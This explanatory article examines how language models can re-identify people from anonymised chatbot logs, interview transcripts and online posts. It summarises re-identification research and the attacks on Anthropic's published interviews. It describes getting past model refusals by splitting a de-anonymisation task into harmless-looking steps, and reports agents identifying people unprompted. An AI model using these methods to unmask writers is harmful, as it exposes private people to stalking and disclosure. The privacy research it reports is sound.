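# Can AI developers safely study real usage data when their own models can re-identify people?

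## What usage data do AI developers study, and what makes it identifiable?

Usage data is the record of what people ask an AI system, what it answers, and what they later tell the company about the experience. Companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), routinely accumulate this data. They study it to catch misuse and to learn how their products affect work and social life. Outsiders want it too, because they can hardly check a developer's claims about its product without it. But people tell chatbots private things, and a reader may still be able to work out whose conversation it was after the company deletes the names. Language models have made this much easier.

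### Interviews, conversations and statistics

Developers interview users to learn what chat logs cannot show. Anthropic says it built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts the interview, because earlier research showed what people used Claude for but much less about how they felt about AI or how its answers affected them. Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool with interviews of 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on a far larger round of interviews, with Claude users in 159 countries. Interviewees at least know that they are being studied, but the questions invite them to describe their jobs and projects at length. For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to publish "de-identified" responses and to share study data with outside researchers or journalists, within the choices a participant makes during the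 session. It may also combine a person's answers with summaries of how that person uses Claude.

Raw conversations are the full text of what users typed and what the model replied. OpenAI retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Misuse first appears in these conversations, sometimes only when an analyst looks across many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The paper also explains that a company would rather not have employees read chats to find misuse, because users share sensitive personal and business information, the content can distress reviewers, and people send millions of messages a day. Anthropic therefore built Clio, renamed Anthropic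 Insights in 2026, which has Claude read the conversations and shows analysts only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations.

Those descriptions and counts are the third kind of material, statistics. A language model answers the same questions about every conversation in a sample, and the company publishes the totals. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) lists some of the questions from one such study: whether the conversation was for work, education or personal purposes, how long the task would have taken without AI, and whether the user handed the task over to Claude or worked on it jointly. The split between handing over and working jointly was roughly even. The figures have become more detailed over time, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks usage by the hour. In that report, Anthropic also acknowledges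 that session data had given it little view of Claude's effects outside the session, so it added a survey.

In a 2026 pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with three outside research groups, a Stanford laboratory studied about 250,000 Claude conversations and found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of them. Earlier research had suggested that people delegate low-stakes chores to AI and keep consequential work for themselves. Only usage data could supply the Stanford finding, because interviews record what people say they delegate. The figure deserves some caution because Claude made the judgement in each case and the Stanford researchers could not read the conversations to check. Anthropic also warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories.

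Findings like this one are also the best argument for giving outside researchers access to usage data. Without it, they can use a developer's published analyses, which tend to focus on the developer's own questions, or public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Privacy is a real obstacle to wider access, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies also face competitive pressure to withhold usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public. Citing users' privacy can therefore serve a company's commercial interests, and it seems reasonable to ask in each case how much of the secrecy the privacy risk requires.

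### How a transcript with no name in it points to a person

In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot to help her outline a talk. She mentions that she is a vet, names the small port where she practises, and explains that the talk is about her study of liver fluke in the local sheep. Then she asks whether to take her levodopa before or after breakfast, and how long she can put off telling her business partners. The developer removes her email address and account handle before anyone studies the conversation.

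The address and the handle were *direct identifiers*, details that identify someone on their own. Her job, her town and her research topic are *quasi-identifiers*. Each fits many people, but together they single her out. A conference programme probably prints the same facts beside her name. Anyone who matches the programme to the transcript has *re-identified* her, meaning they have linked a record without direct identifiers to a particular real person.

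The reader of the transcript also knows something about her health. She never says what is wrong, but doctors prescribe levodopa mainly for Parkinson's disease. This is *attribute disclosure*, which means learning a private fact about an identifiable person from released data, even if no record names them. It can happen without anyone finding her transcript. Suppose the developer published only a table in which every conversation from vets in her town fell under "living with a chronic illness". A neighbour who knows that all three vets there use the chatbot would learn something private about each of them.

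If the developer replaces her account handle with a random code, the conversation becomes *pseudonymised* data, which people can still link to her with further information, such as the key that matches codes to accounts. Destroying the key would not prevent this, because people could also use the conference programme to link the conversation to her. *Anonymised* data is data that nobody can any longer reasonably link to a person, such as a count of how many users asked about medicines in a given month. Legal systems set different standards for "reasonably".

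Companies and courts often prefer the word "de-identified", which causes confusion. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used it for data from which someone has removed or replaced the explicit identifiers. She wanted to distinguish such data from anonymous data, and said that people commonly mistake one for the other. In this sense, "de-identified" describes only how the data was edited, so a reader may still be able to identify the person.

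### Three early failures

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, had a combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and full date of birth that probably no one else shared. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for twenty dollars, shows why such combinations are often unique. It had 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations, so many voters were likely to be the only person on the list with theirs.

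A Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees with names removed but ZIP code, birth date and sex intact. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that patients' privacy was secure. The voter list had the same three details along with names, so Sweeney used it to look for Weld's records. According to *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010), six people in Cambridge shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent his medical records to his office.

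Later work produced a lower estimate than Sweeney's 87%. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the share at 63% using the 2000 census. Ohm notes that the same recalculation gives 61% for the census year Sweeney used, so population change does not explain the gap. Even at these lower estimates, ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out most Americans.

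In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted twenty million search queries from 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced usernames with numbers so that researchers could follow each person's searches over three months, but linking the searches also made people identifiable. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Two *New York Times* reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it, and copies remain online. Of the early cases, this is the closest to a chatbot log, because the identifying details were in what people typed and not in separate columns, such as birth date or postcode, that AOL could have deleted.

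Two months later Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. Their program compared the known ratings with every record in the file and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It declared a match only if the best candidate scored much higher than the second best. Eight ratings with dates were enough to identify 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

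The method works because each subscriber rates a tiny fraction of the films on offer, and almost no two people rate the same ones in the same way. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that the data holder cannot list in advance which columns could identify people, because anyone who happens to know a detail can use it as an identifier. This applies to any rich record of behaviour. The researchers' percentages assume an attacker who already has the ratings. When they tried the attack with the public ratings of fifty users of the film site IMDb, they found just two near-certain matches. However, Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, and most of the fifty were probably not in the file.

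### Practical obscurity

In each of these cases, a skilled person put effort into identifying someone. The *Times* reporters named one of the 650,000 users in print, and few people had any reason to do the same for the rest. American lawyers call the protection that comes from the labour of searching "practical obscurity".

The term comes from a 1989 Supreme Court case in which journalists had asked the FBI for a man's "rap sheet", its compilation of his arrests, charges and convictions. Much of the information in a rap sheet is public somewhere, but according to Salem Press, the entries were scattered across different courthouses and would have been very hard to locate and compile. The Court held that the man still had a privacy interest in the compilation. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised federal agencies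 to apply the same standard whenever a fact is public only to a limited extent.

The vet in the invented transcript also relies on practical obscurity, probably without knowing it. Sweeney's method and the Netflix attack both needed tidy columns that a program could match. Her conversation has no such columns, so until recently a person would have had to read it, notice the clues and search the web for someone who fitted them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used AI agents to do this for $1 to $4 per profile, and concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. The lower cost makes it worthwhile to look for more people, though the researchers do not argue that the models find anything a good investigator would miss.

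### Who might do the identifying

Whether data is safe depends on who is trying to read it. Ohm observes that organisations disclose data to the public, to selected third parties and to their own staff. AI developers must also consider people who obtain stored data against the company's wishes, through a court order or by theft.

A member of the public has only what the developer publishes, plus the open web. Privacy regulators in the UK test anonymity by imagining a *motivated intruder*, a competent person without inside access who tries to identify someone in released data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) applies this test to the company's own releases and assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models available. It also counts an attack as successful if the intruder can narrow the field to a small set of real people. How small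 a set is acceptable depends on the topic, since narrowing the field to twenty people matters less if the data shows that one of them likes swimming than if it shows that one of them wants to end a relationship. The appendix cannot settle how long a release will stay anonymous. Released data can circulate for years, as the AOL files still do, so it has to withstand later models as well as today's.

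An approved outside researcher may see more than the public does, but the company knows who the researcher is and can hold them to a contract. Safety depends on how much the researcher receives and which questions they may ask. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, researchers received descriptions and counts of groups and never saw a conversation. Anthropic therefore reasoned that a malicious researcher could do harm only through the design of the study, which its staff reviewed. A researcher who receives interview transcripts could do harm much more easily.

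A developer's own staff can identify a user without any clues from the text if they can look up the account. Removing names from a published file doesn't prevent this, so protection depends on who can open a conversation, for what purpose, and who checks. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues describe a small number of authorised staff who can open individual records within a group. The two statements are compatible if the first applies to research and the second to safety investigations, but users have to take that boundary on trust. The threat model that Anthropic published in 2026 explicitly excludes the company's internal use of Clio and the security of its infrastructure.

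Courts can order AI developers to hand over stored conversations. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to news organisations and other plaintiffs suing it for copyright infringement, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the company fought the demand and then complied. In March a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs are looking for copied articles, and the January order at least covered de-identified logs. A thief would take the conversations as the company stores them, possibly with account details attached. Careful publication does not protect against court orders or theft,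 because the company still stores the conversations behind any table it publishes. It can reduce the risk by keeping fewer conversations, and for less time.

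## How well can language models identify people from anonymous text?

An investigator who wants to name the writer of an anonymous text has to work out facts about the writer and then find a person who fits them. Language models could already do the first step well in 2023. In 2026 several research groups showed that models can do both, and by the end of that year the newest models could often name a writer without searching for anything. Success depends heavily on how much the writer has revealed or published, so the success rate for one group of people may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

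### Deducing facts about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of attribute inference by language models, which means deducing personal facts from what someone writes. The researchers collected 520 profiles from Reddit, where people post under usernames. They read the comments and recorded what they could establish about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, which took about 112 hours. Then they gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 performed best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers estimated that the models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers.

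These figures measure the models' agreement with careful human readers. Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, so a model and a reader could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a comment. However, the readers, unlike the models, could see which community each comment came from and use a search engine.

Models do well at this partly because they recognise clues that writers don't realise they are giving. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual manoeuvre. Deleting the obvious details therefore only partly protects the writer. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

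Inference of this kind is enough to harm someone whose identity the attacker already knows. A model would easily connect the vet's levodopa with Parkinson's disease. For everyone else, the attacker still has to use the list of facts to work out the person's name.

### From facts to a name

Lermen and colleagues built an end-to-end re-identification attack modelled on Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack, using language models wherever the older method needed structured data.

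In the newer attack, a model first reads everything a user has posted and writes a short profile of details that might distinguish the person, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. Narayanan and Shmatikov didn't need this step because their data was already organized into columns of films, ratings and dates.

Next, the attacker searches for people with similar profiles. Lermen and colleagues converted each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they have no words in common, so a search can match "farm vet" with "livestock practice". A program like the Netflix one, which scored each subscriber by the films on both lists, could not make that match. Computers can also compare embeddings quickly, so a single search can cover tens of thousands of people.

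The search produces a shortlist of profiles, and a model then reasons through them side by side and picks the one that fits best. In some tests, a stronger model then checked that choice against the fuller evidence. The Netflix program had no equivalent step and could only accept or reject the highest-scoring record.

Finally, the attacker calibrates, deciding how sure to be before naming anyone. Narayanan and Shmatikov used the gap between the best and second-best scores. Lermen and colleagues asked the model how confident it was. When they had thousands of proposed matches, they instead had a model compare them in pairs and rank them by plausibility. The attacker then keeps only the matches above some cutoff. *Precision* is the share of the attack's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of targets it correctly identifies. A higher cutoff raises precision but lowers recall, so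 a recall figure means little without the corresponding precision.

### What the attacks achieved

Before building the four-stage attack, Lermen and colleagues tested a simpler method using an AI agent that could search the web. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links from the summary, and asked the agent to find the person. It named the right person for 226 users and the wrong one for 25, and almost always declined to guess on the rest. It therefore identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent did less well with two smaller groups of Reddit users, finding 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had posted about careers in software, many of whom never mentioned an employer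 or a project.

Results from the open web are hard to interpret because outsiders cannot tell how much the search engine contributed. The researchers therefore ran the four-stage attack on fixed pools of candidates, where they could change the cutoff and turn stages off. In the largest test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the full attack found 45.1% of them. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from a model reading the shortlist. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%, but this is a weak comparison because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings, not job histories.

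The 45.1% figure is also less exact than it looks. At 99% precision, the attack can make only four or five mistakes in about 450 guesses, so one or two confident errors can change the result substantially. In a separate analysis of the same task with the same number of candidates, recall at 99% precision was 33.0%.

The other tests used Reddit users whose activity the researchers had divided in two, so that they knew which halves belonged together.

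| Test | Candidates | Netflix-style method, 99% precision | Full attack, 99% precision | Full attack, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Earlier to later Reddit comments by the same user | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Film opinions in two sets of Reddit communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

In the film test, the attack used only what people had said about films. Only one film appeared in both halves for nearly half of the users. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in both halves. By contrast, in the test on earlier and later comments, each half held at least a hundred comments on any subject, with a year's gap between the halves. Because the amount a person has written matters a great deal, developers have a reason to avoid releasing many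 conversations under one user code, the way AOL released searches.

Recall falls only gradually as the pool of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues varied the number of Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The line they fitted to all their pool sizes, from ten candidates upwards, drops by roughly nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. They extended that line to project 45% recall with a million candidates and 27% with a hundred million. The second projection is for a pool about a thousand times larger than any they tested, and should be read as a guess. Small pools seem at least as relevant to usage data as large ones, because a conversation often narrows the pool by itself. Once an attacker knows a user's town and profession, only a handful of candidates may be left, and with ten candidates the attack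 found 90% of its targets.

Two other groups reached similar conclusions by different methods. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, recovered texts by the same author from pools of tens of thousands, with accuracy well above chance. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave general-purpose agents the Netflix data and plain instructions, without the hand-built scoring of the 2008 method. The agents had to identify one subscriber among 1,000 from two ratings that the researchers had deliberately made inexact. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method, depending on how much date error it tolerated. An agent running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, but caught up when it had four or more ratings.

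Ko and colleagues also re-examined the AOL searches. They picked 40 search histories that repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any containing searches for the user's own name. For 10 of the 40, an agent with web access found a name that they could support with public evidence. The researchers had selected promising cases, so the proportion doesn't apply to AOL users in general. But the result does suggest that the two *New York Times* reporters who found Thelma Arnold could have found many more people with more time.

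### Would more cautious people be as easy to find?

Researchers can score an attack only if they know who the users really are, so they can't test it on people who have successfully hidden their identities. All 338 Hacker News users in the agent test had published a link to their real identity. They presumably worried less about anonymity than most people who use a pseudonym, and so left more clues in their posts. The researchers' edits also left in many details, including universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Splitting one Reddit account in half introduces a different bias, because a person who opens a second account to discuss something private may write about different subjects there, and in a different tone. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons.

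However, the attack dates from February 2026 and used models that are now several generations old, so the published recall may be too low for current models. More reasoning by the same model raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test and doubled it in the film test, so better models would probably help too. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The published recall is probably still too high for a cautious user who says little about herself, but it may well be too low by now for someone who discusses her job at length with a chatbot.

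Lermen and colleagues trust their precision more. They see no reason for a well-calibrated attack to guess wrongly more often about an average internet user than about the people in their tests. They may be right about the rate of wrong guesses, but precision also depends on how many of the targets the attacker could possibly find.

### When most people have no match

In the main tests, every target had a true match in the pool. When a real attacker tries to match a file of conversations to LinkedIn, many of the people in the file will have no LinkedIn page, and any name the attack gives for them will be wrong.

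The following numbers are an illustration and not a result from any study. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 profiles, each with a true match, and the attack achieves 45% recall at 99% precision. It names 4,500 people correctly and about 45 incorrectly. Now suppose that only one profile in ten has a match. The attack can find at most 1,000 people, and at the same recall it finds 450. The number of wrong names depends on how often the attack is fooled by the other 9,000 profiles. Lermen and colleagues give the general relation as

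precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of profiles with a true match, T is the recall, M is the share of matchable profiles for which the attack names the wrong person, and F is the share of unmatchable profiles for which it names anyone at all. In the illustration T is 45% and M is about 0.45%. The tests with a match for every target cannot supply F, so the table tries three values.

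| Profiles with a true match | F | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 10,000 | does not apply | 4,500 | 45 | 99% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.45% | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 5% | 450 | 455 | 50% |

If the attack names a wrong person no more often for people without a match than for people with one, precision falls only to 91%. If it names someone for one in twenty people without a match, half of its answers identify the wrong person, who may have to explain a stranger's conversations.

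An attacker can respond by raising the cutoff and naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the Reddit histories by adding 5,000 users with no match in the pool. They calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, a version of the attack would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. This is their most alarming result, but the evidence for it is weak. To reach that precision, the attack would have to name someone for at most about one in a million of the profiles with no match. A test of 5,000 such profiles is too small to distinguish that rate from one in 5,000, even if none of them is given a wrong name at the chosen cutoff. At one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

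Attempts to identify people from real data can have low precision. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports an attack on search data anonymised to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act. In one part of the test, 16 of 127 claimed identifications were correct, and in two automated parts, 23 of 482 and 54 of 797 were. Precision this low would hinder anyone trying to expose users in bulk, but it offers much less protection from a stalker or an employer who is interested in one person and can check a short list of names by hand.

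### Recognising a writer without a search

All of these attacks compare a text with some other source, but models have also reportedly named authors from the text alone. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, with no web search and no information about her account. It also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. One reader objected that Piper might be a natural guess because she was known for giving models this test. However, Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported the same result with a passage from a 2019 book by one of its own journalists, Tom Chivers. *claude knows who you are* also reported this result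 with blog posts by its writer, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality.

Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude could not identify them. In one case it guessed two other members of the private chat group where the friend had posted the text. People who talk to each other a lot pick up each other's writing habits, so even a wrong guess can lead an attacker to the author's friends.

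*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and had the record of who wrote each review. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of the reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers to choose from.

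The same model gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. Earlier in the year, asking models to name an author without a list of candidates had looked less promising. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked models to name a paper's author from its title and abstract, but the answers were so patchy that they switched to offering five candidates.

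Accuracy varies greatly from person to person. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of those by users who had not posted there at all. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate how familiar they were with each name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated as unfamiliar, and 76% of those by reviewers it rated as very familiar. The model is recalling people whose writing was probably in its training data. Most chatbot users have published too little for this to work, but academics, journalists and prolific forum users are at high risk of being identified. More people are also becoming identifiable. On Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% when it reasoned for as long as it could, though this result comes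 from a small number of accounts.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether its answers are correct. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. This is better evidence about precision than a test in which every target has a match, because many of the writers were people the model had not learned about. An attacker could discard the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

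It is less clear how much of this comes from recognizing style. The models' own explanations are poor evidence. Piper found the reasons they gave for naming her were often nonsense, and she suspects the models invent them afterwards. Desai and colleagues found that nearly all the checkable facts in several models' explanations were true, but the models may not have used those facts to reach their answers.

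Researchers tested whether Opus 5.5 could name an author of a new research paper, using just 34 papers. It succeeded for 12% of them when given only keywords about the topic, 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text, so knowing who works on a topic accounts for only part of the result. The researchers also had a model reword texts to hide the author's style but keep the meaning. Accuracy on a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15%, which suggests that wording matters a lot there. On research papers it fell only from 35% to 31% for Opus 5.5, presumably because the subject and citations still identified the authors.

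People can make their writing harder to attribute by disguising their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) confirmed this in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, but concluded that the original experiment had probably overstated the benefit. Few people would take the trouble to disguise their style when asking a chatbot about, for example, their medication.

### Do models refuse to identify people?

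Developers could train their models to refuse these requests, but so far they have mostly not done so. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, depending on the provider. Google's models refused most often, but many of their refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered an unrelated filter.

Refusal rates were no higher three years later. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models they tested, but still on fewer than 2% of texts. These figures are for the API, the interface programmers use to access a model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The underlying model was the same, so Anthropic could evidently make it refuse much more often than it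 does. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

More refusals would stop people who paste in a text and ask who wrote it. They would do less against the attack that Lermen and colleagues built, because none of its steps has to mention identification. The attack summarises someone's posts, searches for similar profiles and ranks candidates, all of which recruiters and marketers ask models to do every day. The researchers are therefore pessimistic that providers could detect it.

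Models sometimes identify people without being asked to, so there is no request to refuse. Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymised source and a second source with overlapping details, and asked only for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 named the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. Standing instructions to protect privacy reduced this behaviour, but they also made the agents worse at the task.

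Such instructions do not work reliably either. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) told search-enabled models not to identify the speakers in synthetic interviews, but the models still named someone in 727 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of the attempts where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found the name, so anyone with access to the search record could read it. Two open-weight models were among the most accurate in their study. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer, where no provider can see what they ask.

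## What happened when Anthropic published 1,250 interview transcripts?

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews that Claude had conducted with people about using AI at work. Within a day, an outside researcher had begun matching some transcripts to the scientific papers the interviewees described. Most of the attacks in the previous section targeted test profiles that researchers had prepared from public accounts. Here the targets were participants in Anthropic's own study, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts before publishing them.

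### How the interviews worked

Anthropic Interviewer works in three stages. Researchers set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts a plan and questions for them to revise. Claude then interviews each participant in a chat window, choosing follow-up questions based on the answers. Finally, Claude and the researchers look for common themes and pick out quotations. For the first large test, Anthropic recruited people through crowdwork platforms, where they sign up for short online tasks, and accepted only those whose main job was not crowdwork. Claude interviewed 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists, for about 10 to 15 minutes each.

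Anthropic put the transcripts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models, so that other researchers could explore them. About 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as collaboration, but only 47% of the tasks in Anthropic's latest analysis of Claude conversations looked collaborative. Anthropic suggested several explanations, including that people see their own use as more collaborative than it is. Reading what the participants said helps outsiders judge between these explanations, which was a good reason to publish the transcripts. According to Anthropic, every participant had consented to both the research and the public release.

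### Why the questions drew out identifying detail

Claude opened each scientist's interview by asking them to describe a recent research project, from the initial idea to the final output. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, wondered how she would have answered and decided to test the scientists' transcripts. Li (2026) explains in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that scientists describe their projects in specialised terms, and that an unusual problem and an unusual contribution together can point to a single publication. Publications are easy to search and name their authors. The invented vet's study of liver fluke would identify her for the same reason.

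Claude's follow-up questions made some participants easier to identify. In several of the interviews that Li matched, the participant said little at first, and the project became identifiable only as Claude asked for more. Li told Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that people share information gradually in such interviews and may not realise how much they have shared. This is hard to avoid entirely, because researchers run interviews to get more detail than a questionnaire provides. However, Anthropic wanted to know how scientists use AI, and Claude could have asked about that without first asking for the history of a particular project.

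### Matching transcripts to people

Li had a model pick out the transcripts that discussed a specific published work, such as a paper or a dissertation. It found 24 among the 125 scientists' transcripts. For each one, an AI agent with web search looked for publications that matched the description, gave reasons for and against each candidate, and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. Li repeated the searches until no new candidate received the top rating. She avoided refusals by dividing the work into steps that looked harmless. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so one pass through all 24 transcripts would cost under $12. She had similar success typing requests into ordinary chatbots.

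Seven transcripts produced a top-rated match. Li compared each one with the matching publication and accepted six, where details such as the methods, timeline and team make-up agreed. She could also recover some of the information that Anthropic had redacted. The six accepted matches account for a quarter of the transcripts she tried, but only about 5% of the scientists in the dataset.

Matching an interview to a publication does not always identify the speaker. Some of Li's matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. This is still a serious exposure. It would probably count as a successful attack under the test that Anthropic later applied to its own releases, because it usually narrows the candidates to a small group. The speaker's co-authors could probably also tell who was speaking, and they may be the people the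 speaker would most want to keep the interview from.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in the same transcripts. They used the kind of search agent they had used on Hacker News profiles and did not divide the task into harmless-looking steps. The agent named 11 people and refused or declined to guess for the other 22. The researchers judged 9 of the 11 names correct and rejected two because something in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Nicholas Carlini, a member of the team who worked at Anthropic, advised on the research.

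Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues could confirm their matches, because the dataset omits participants' names. A close match between a transcript and a paper is strong evidence that the participant was describing that project, but weaker evidence that they were an author, since they could have exaggerated their part in a colleague's work. Li sent Anthropic a few of her matches to verify, but she does not report that the company confirmed or denied any.

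In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) later extended the attack to all 1,250 transcripts and found 53 that they could trace to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Wen and Li then applied a stricter rule. Their first pass produced a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of these the model had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business. They reran those 60 cases, which yielded 11 more names, and then searched up to four times for each of the 72 people named. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of the four searches, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two names passed. They found one more by asking the model to look for works that fitted the interview, without telling it to identify anyone.

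| Study | Transcripts tried | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | A specific publication, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | A named person, checked by hand |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | A person or small group, checked by hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in repeated searches |

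On these figures, attackers could find about 3% or 4% of all participants. The true share could be lower, because a model can repeat the same mistake in four searches. It could also be higher, because the repeated searches probably discarded some correct names and because Wen and Li used GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, for most of the work.

The risk also varied by group. Wen and Li confirmed the identities of a larger share of scientists than of other workers, and of only three of the 125 creatives. The searches that found scientists mostly led to academic websites, while those that found other workers led to professional and business pages. In both groups, the search terms often came from participants' first answers, which described their background, employer and expertise. Rewording the opening question might therefore have protected many of them with little downside, although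 Li's examples show that the follow-up questions needed attention too.

### Had the participants agreed to this?

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December, the day after the release. She asked the company to withdraw the dataset, or at least hide it temporarily, and to explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. The researcher responsible for the dataset and Anthropic's privacy team replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that Anthropic had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. They described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

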